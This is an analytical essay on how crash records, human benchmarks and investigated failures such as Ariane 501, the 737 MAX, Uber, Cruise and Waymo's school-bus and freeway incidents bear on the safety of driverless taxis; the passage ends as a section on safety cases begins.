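Driverless taxis have a better-documented service record than most industrial software. In the United States, their operators must report crashes to NHTSA, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Researchers can divide crashes by miles to get a crash rate, then compare it with a human benchmark, the rate for human drivers in similar places. People disagree about which crashes and which human drivers to count.

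### What operators have to report

NHTSA created the reporting system in 2021 through its Standing General Order, which applies only to companies that the agency names. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, including those just after a person takes over.

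The operator of an automated driving system must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must report crashes with less damage only in some cases, such as when its own car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

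Until June 2025, the reporting rules covered almost any contact. One earlier report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than safer driving.

Companies don't have to report their mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA turned down requests to require it. The agency considers its crash-reporting order an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal one, but crash counts without mileage are easy to misread. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles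 County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. However, the fleet was growing quickly, and its crash rate per mile fell.

### Choosing a human benchmark

Human crash rates usually come from police records, which leave out many crashes. Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate that drivers don't report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. One way to correct for this is to raise the human rate. If police record two injury crashes per million miles and 32% of all injury crashes go unreported, the corrected rate is 2/0.68, or about 2.9. Another is to exclude driverless crashes so minor that a human driver wouldn't have reported them.

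The two rates also have to count the same thing. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look more than 70% worse.

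Crash rates can differ between parts of the same city, so a driverless taxi fleet should be compared with human drivers on the same mixture of streets. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4 crashes per million miles. If the fleet does half its driving downtown, it should be compared with 4.0, the rate human drivers would have if they did the same.

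### The IIHS study of July 2026

The fullest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024 that companies had filed under NHTSA's order. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event did not qualify as a crash, and two more with unusable narratives, which left 736 crashes.

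All three researchers helped code the narratives, judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted both the 80 crashes coded "yes" and the 79 coded "maybe". Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver.

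Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles in this period, so their 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. For human drivers, the researchers used police records and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
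|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The combined human rate depends mainly on Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most, while Waymo did nearly a third of its driving in San Francisco. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the benchmark to about 3.84 and the reduction to 67%, so the difference in the mix of cities has little effect in this comparison.

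The rate at which Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front in two-vehicle crashes was 91% below the human rate, and the rate at which they were hit from behind was 40% below it. Crashes with cyclists were the exception, at 19% above the human rate. But there were only three of them, and the 95% interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

### How much could 64 crashes be due to chance?

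Even if Waymo's underlying risk had stayed the same, another 50 million miles would probably not have produced exactly 64 crashes. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate.

The 95% interval for the true average is about 49 to 82 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. An average of 49 would produce 64 or more crashes only about 2.5% of the time, and an average of 82 would produce 64 or fewer about as rarely. The approximation 64 ± 1.96√64 gives nearly the same interval, 48 to 80.

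At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 crashes, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. In Austin, luck could easily explain the difference, because the cars had only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The confidence interval for two crashes is about 0.2 to 7.2, or 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

The coding of the narratives is a bigger source of doubt, which the interval does not account for. Waymo had 25 driverless crashes (0.5 per million miles) if only the definite cases count, but 372 (7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate) if every driverless crash in the cleaned file counts. The result therefore depends on leaving out minor contacts that human drivers rarely report.

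Waymo's crash rate would reach the human rate only if people would normally report 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes that the researchers excluded. That seems unlikely, because companies' reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of all the crashes that the researchers judged unreportable, compared with 68% of those they judged definitely reportable.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their San Francisco benchmark covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. The federal mileage estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes with $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may raise the recorded human crash rate in Phoenix.

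### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers use the same federal crash reports but concentrate on outcomes that are easier to identify in both sets of records, such as injuries and inflated airbags, instead of judging each narrative. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Waymo's rates of injury, serious-injury and airbag crashes were all significantly below the human benchmarks. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

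In September 2026 the company extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to the end of June. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

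In the longer record, Waymo's cars had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 88 of these that injured someone, compared with 169 expected, and they account for nearly half of its injury crashes. A driverless car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

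Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are much higher than those of IIHS. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas IIHS found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis drive, while IIHS averages over a much larger area. Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, but it relies on a more complicated model.

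Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting every alleged injury, however slight. That is 55% below the IIHS benchmark of 1.49, which is not corrected for unreported crashes. This comparison uses the figures least favourable to Waymo. It is only a rough check because the cities and dates do not match exactly, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage much more than whether it has one.

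### From damaged bumpers to serious injuries

Evidence is plentiful for minor crashes and becomes scarcer as the harm gets worse. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 43 reportable crashes without injuries, a rate 63% below that of human drivers.

Insurance claims provide a check on police records, because a person can claim for damage without calling the police. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims against Waymo were 76% less frequent, and there were no bodily-injury claims. A later study of about 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims depend on who was liable as well as on who crashed,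 so they do not measure the crash rate directly, but they make it harder to attribute Waymo's results to gaps in police records.

Driverless cars can travel empty, which complicates comparisons of injury rates. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Six of those 31 crashes involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If these outcomes had been as common for empty cars as for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Even if all 29 had caused injuries, the rate would be 0.58 per million miles, about 61% below the rate for human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

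Waymo also points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the driving itself is safer.

Serious injuries are rare enough that a few cases could change the percentage. The 95% interval for three crashes is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even nine would be 84% fewer than the 58 expected, so the evidence of a large reduction is strong. But Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it receives a police report confirming how badly people were hurt, so one or two late reports would noticeably change the count.

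### What the record can show about deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes among Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. At the human rate in its data, 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one such vehicle. There was a 33% chance of seeing none even if the cars were only as safe as human drivers.

At least two people have died since then in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. The Waymo cars did not start these collisions, but both crashes belong in the comparison because the human benchmark also includes vehicles that someone else hit.

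Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that RAND calculated would be needed if there were no deaths. With two deaths, the same calculation gives about 580 million miles.

A comparison of vehicles in fatal crashes fits the available data more closely. At the IIHS benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six such vehicles. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were the only fatal ones, the chance of seeing two or fewer at the human rate would be about 6%. This suggests a lower rate than the human one but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo's data on serious injuries and deaths contain only three crashes, so one more could have been fatal, which would raise the chance to about 15%.

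Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. It argues that its cars avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. This is a sensible reason to expect fewer deaths, and the reduction in serious injuries supports that expectation. But driverless cars might cause rare kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't, and Waymo's mileage is too low to rule that out.

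### New software and selected roads

All these totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them by version would leave too few crashes for useful statistics. It relies on tests before release to decide whether each new version is safe. Waymo describes the limits of crash data fairly, but those limits also mean that the long record cannot by itself justify the next update.

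The rarer a type of crash is, the longer it takes to notice that a software update has made it more frequent. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026. At Waymo's recent rates, that is about eight injury crashes a month, so analysts would probably notice within a month or two if an update doubled the rate. Serious injuries have occurred only about once in 90 million miles, or eight months of driving in California, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

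Another common objection is that Waymo chooses where to drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by comparing drivers in the same areas and leaving out freeways. It does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities in the comparison has much snow.

Some of the remaining differences favour Waymo and others count against it. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, although the limit was unknown for many human crashes. Lower speeds should make injuries less likely. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which may mean it drives more at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody has published the mileage needed to separate these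 effects. The results therefore apply to the places where Waymo has driven. Snowy cities need separate evidence, and so do freeways, where Waymo suspended driving for more than two months in 2026.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace typical human driving. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but researchers don't know how many miles such people drive.

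### Remote staff and company mileage

Waymo's cars can signal remote staff for help in confusing situations. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo says that its staff provide information while the car does the driving, and that an outside audit supports this description.

For a passenger or a pedestrian, the crash rate that matters is that of the whole service, including any help from staff. That rate shouldn't be credited to the software alone, because the same software might have a different record if Waymo expanded faster than it could hire and train remote staff, or if the phone network failed. NHTSA's crash data don't distinguish between advising a car and driving it remotely, so outsiders cannot easily study the difference.

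IIHS worked independently of Waymo but had to use the company's mileage. The 68% advantage would disappear if the true distance were about 15.8 million miles instead of 50 million, which would mean Waymo had overstated it more than threefold. Regular filings with California's regulator make such an error harder to hide, although Waymo also supplies those figures.

The crash reports also come from companies. NHTSA has not required independent verification, because it wants reports quickly, but it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. Companies that break the reporting rules face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. These safeguards help but don't guarantee honesty. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, another driverless taxi company, which had failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian.

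Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026. If that share applied to the whole record, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, which is about twice its rate over all miles but still well below the human benchmark of 3.77. A fair comparison with human taxis would also have to account for the taxis' empty miles. The extra traffic from empty driving would cancel the overall reduction in injury crashes only if Waymo's cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

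### Hazards that an average can hide

A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still have a serious fault. If Waymo's cars mishandled one unusual situation and injured somebody once every ten million miles as a result, the company's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still 80% below its human benchmark. Someone watching only the average would miss the fault, but an investigator who read the crash reports might spot the pattern after two or three cases.

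Crash rates omit harm that a driverless car causes without a collision. For example, if a car blocks a fire engine for five minutes, a person in a burning building may die. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix such problems and considers a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews a danger to the public. In response to a related complaint, Waymo correctly points out that its data include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars. But crash data do not cover delays to ambulances or fire engines, which need separate records.

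### What other operators allow outsiders to calculate

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Outsiders can learn more about some of its competitors than about others.

| Operator | Available crash information | Available mileage | What outsiders can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Federal reports, with company files that link them to injuries and places | Driverless miles by city | Crash rates by city, severity and crash type |
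| Zoox | Federal reports | No regular driverless total | Counts and types of crash, but no reliable rate |
| Tesla | Federal reports, with narratives withheld in 2025 | No regular driverless total by city | Counts, with little information about what happened |
| Baidu | No comparable public file for its Chinese fleet | Company totals | Distance driven, but no independent crash rate |

The crash count for Zoox, an Amazon company, doesn't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers unless their mileage is also known. IIHS judged 10 of Zoox's 53 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. If the cars had covered two million miles, that would be five crashes per million miles, which is worse than the human benchmark. If they had covered 20 million, it would be 0.5, which is better than Waymo's rate.

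Tesla's reports pose another problem. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. IIHS needed the narratives to decide which crashes were serious enough to count, so it could not apply its method to a report whose narrative was withheld, even if Tesla published its mileage.

Most Teslas on the road use Level 2 driver assistance, which a person must supervise. Manufacturers must report a Level 2 crash only if it is fairly serious, and they may not hear about every crash in a privately owned car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company that receives more data from its cars may report more crashes for that reason alone. Tesla's figures for supervised driving are therefore not a substitute for a driverless crash rate.

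Baidu runs most of its driverless taxis in China, while NHTSA's order covers only crashes on American roads. The company has announced large totals for rides and distance, but outsiders have no list of individual crashes to compare with those totals. They cannot check what Baidu counts as a crash or build a matching benchmark for the Chinese cities where it operates.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage every month in a standard format, divided by location and by whether a human driver was supervising. It also wants one clear record for each crash, with standard codes for damage and injury. These changes would cost companies little compared with running a taxi fleet, and would let researchers calculate crash rates without reading hundreds of narratives. NHTSA is planning to turn its order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to require mileage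 reports.

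## Failures of approved systems in service

To find out why a system fails, which a crash rate can't show, investigators reconstruct individual failures and compare them with what engineers had checked beforehand. Often the engineers had checked a good deal, but under a false assumption about the flight, the pilot or the street.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, destroying the four scientific satellites on board. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

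*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss of the rocket to a single number conversion. Software in the inertial reference unit converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value no longer fitted. The unit shut down and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart. The backup unit couldn't help because it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier.

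The engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They believed that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The calculation that failed on Ariane 5 served no purpose after lift-off.

Testing the unit against its specification could not reveal the problem, because the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. When engineers simulated the complete rocket, they used a model of the unit instead of the real one. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the real software with the trajectory from the flight. The same test with the planned trajectory would very probably have exposed the problem before launch. A formal proof would have helped only if somebody had rechecked its precondition for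 the new rocket.

### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

The software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

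After simulator tests, Boeing classified the effect of a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out this design, because no single failure is allowed to have a catastrophic effect. The FAA, which had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, certified the aircraft.

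The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those simulator tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false reading also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts, so the pilots on the two flights faced several problems at once instead of the single one in the tests. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognize the movement and promptly counter it with an existing procedure. On the first flight, a Lion Air service from Jakarta in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

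The missing test was a simulator session in which ordinary airline pilots faced an unexpected false reading soon after take-off. Boeing already had some evidence that pilots could respond too slowly. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had called the outcome catastrophic.

Evidence from service came too late or was incomplete. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the crew's written report didn't mention that they had switched off the motor or that the control column had been shaking, so the mechanics did not know how serious the fault was. After the crash, the FAA told all crews how to respond, but its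 instructions rested on another untested assumption about pilots. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the surface by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an automated Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a test vehicle with a safety driver, not an approved system, and Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads. But Uber had wrongly judged the software and the driver together to be safe enough for those roads.

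According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

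The software did not recognize an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited another second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms and relied on the driver to act in the meantime, but the driver had been watching a television show on a phone.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

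A track test with a dummy and a bicycle, away from any crosswalk, could have exposed the software fault. The fault in supervision was even easier to find, because Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers. It seldom reviewed the recordings, which would have shown how often the drivers looked away. People watching a machine that nearly always drives well tend to stop paying attention. The driver was therefore least likely to be ready for the rare failures that mattered most, so Uber could not treat the software and the driver as independent safeguards.

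### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, unlike Uber, had permits from California's regulators to carry passengers without a driver. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

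Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, which is usually sensible because another vehicle could hit a car that stays in its lane. But the software had wrongly classified this crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have been aware of the impact and not have driven on without checking.

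Many crash simulations end at first contact because they are meant to test whether the car can avoid it. Tests that continued after the impact, with a person on the ground in front of or under the car, could have revealed the danger.

The crash also showed that deployment evidence can be incomplete when it comes from the company that runs the system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the playback, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so anyone relying on them would have learned that another driver had started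 the collision but not what the Cruise car's most dangerous action was. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving past them while the signals were still on.

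Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the program, which predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

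NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. After what the filing calls "successful validation", Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, and according to The Washington Times, the district said five of them came after Waymo had told it the software was updated. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that can't explain the violations in 2026, including one on 25 March that federal investigators added to their inquiry, according to Talk1370.

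NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a violation in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus that morning.

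This violation had a different cause from the one in the recall filing. Even if the fix had worked as Waymo intended, the car would still have passed the bus, because one wrong answer from a remote worker was enough. Waymo could not have found the problem by testing the driving software alone. It would also have had to test its remote staff with the same question, the same video and a similar time limit.

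In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

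The fix shows how an update can pass its tests without solving the problem. Engineers who have found one cause can replay the recorded incidents and confirm that the new software handles them. But the public needs the car to stay stopped for school buses regardless of what might make it move. By the 3/r rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take 3,000 representative encounters, including those in which the car asks for help, without a violation. A dozen replayed incidents are far too few, and they all come from the fault the engineers already know about.

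### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The first two rows of the table come from the recall filing for the spring incidents, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
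|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Continued driverless freeway service |
| 9 November | 3 | Paused driverless freeway service nationwide after California's ban, and filed another recall |

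Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between cones separating a closed lane from an open one in the Bay Area. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The new software was supposed to correct both errors and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, while *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on 29 July.

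On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the agency's reference to "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

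On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is still working on a remedy, and for now its cars are staying off freeways unless a specialist is behind the wheel. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing a fix for this problem on 6 November.

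Waymo hasn't published enough about the autumn entries to show whether the June software failed at its original task or encountered a new kind of closure. In either case, testers needed a much wider sample of closures than those in Phoenix and the Bay Area, with different signs, cone spacing, lighting and nearby traffic. Supervised drives past several hundred active closures would have been better evidence for resuming service than a successful replay of the spring incidents.

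All 13 spring entries fell on only three days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they reach the same confusing cones, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. Treating the 13 entries as independent events would therefore overstate how much they reveal about the range of closures that the software handles wrongly. Clustering also increases the danger, since a road crew might face several cars in one night.

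### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

Waymo's low overall crash rate is compatible with all of these failures, because most of the violations caused no crash and a few injuries would hardly have changed the rate.

In the seven weeks when Waymo's cars received the 12 school-bus citations, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 15 million miles in total. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance, compared with more than 50 for human drivers. If each cited violation had a one-in-50 chance of injuring a child, the risk would be appalling, but it would have added only about a quarter of a crash to the expected ten.

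The crash comparison is even less relevant to the construction zones because it leaves out freeways. The absence of collisions also doesn't show that driving into a closure is fairly safe. Even if the 24 entries in the table were independent, zero collisions would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision in about one entry in eight.

Waymo's supporters could object that banning a car with a good safety record pushes passengers towards human drivers, who crash more often. This is a serious objection to banning the whole service, but a much weaker one to banning it only from freeways, where Waymo's record is short and one fix had already failed to stop the incursions. Regulators were right not to wait until injuries to road workers reached statistical significance.

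### From one case to a failure rate

One well-investigated case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and often to establish its mechanism, which engineers can then look for in other systems. After Ariane 501, for instance, anyone reusing software had good reason to recheck the range of every value it handles.

A single failure is a poor guide to how often that kind of failure will happen. If a fleet has had one failure of a certain kind, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same distance is about 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than 200 to one. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate was useful for deciding on a recall, but narrowing the range to tenfold required assumptions beyond the crash itself.

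Regulators sometimes have to act on such estimates. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. NHTSA did not need a precise rate to open the school-bus investigation after a single incident in Atlanta. The automated fleet was covering so many miles that NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

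Investigated cases are also a biased sample, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Few cyclists have a camera to record cars that pass too closely, so such passes could be more common than the school-bus violations and attract less attention. The school-bus record has the same gaps as the FDA's medical device reports. Waymo's recall filing gives neither the number of stopped buses its cars had encountered nor an estimate of unrecorded violations.

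## Safety cases and approval rules that join both kinds of evidence

A regulator deciding whether a driverless car may carry passengers might have proofs about its planning software, simulated crash rates, years of service records and a file of investigated failures. The regulator cannot simply add these together, because each is evidence about a different question. A safety case is a structured argument that links such evidence to a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

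Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for these arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. A claim such as "the car is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support, so the developers make it more precise and divide it into subclaims until evidence directly supports each one. Every division needs a "side claim", which explains why the subclaims are enough to justify the claim above them. Anything the developers assert without support is an assumption.

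A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, such as a measured crash rate well above the claimed one. Others only undercut the support for a claim. A flaw in the simulator, for example, makes simulated results unreliable but doesn't show that the car is unsafe.

### A safety case for a left turn

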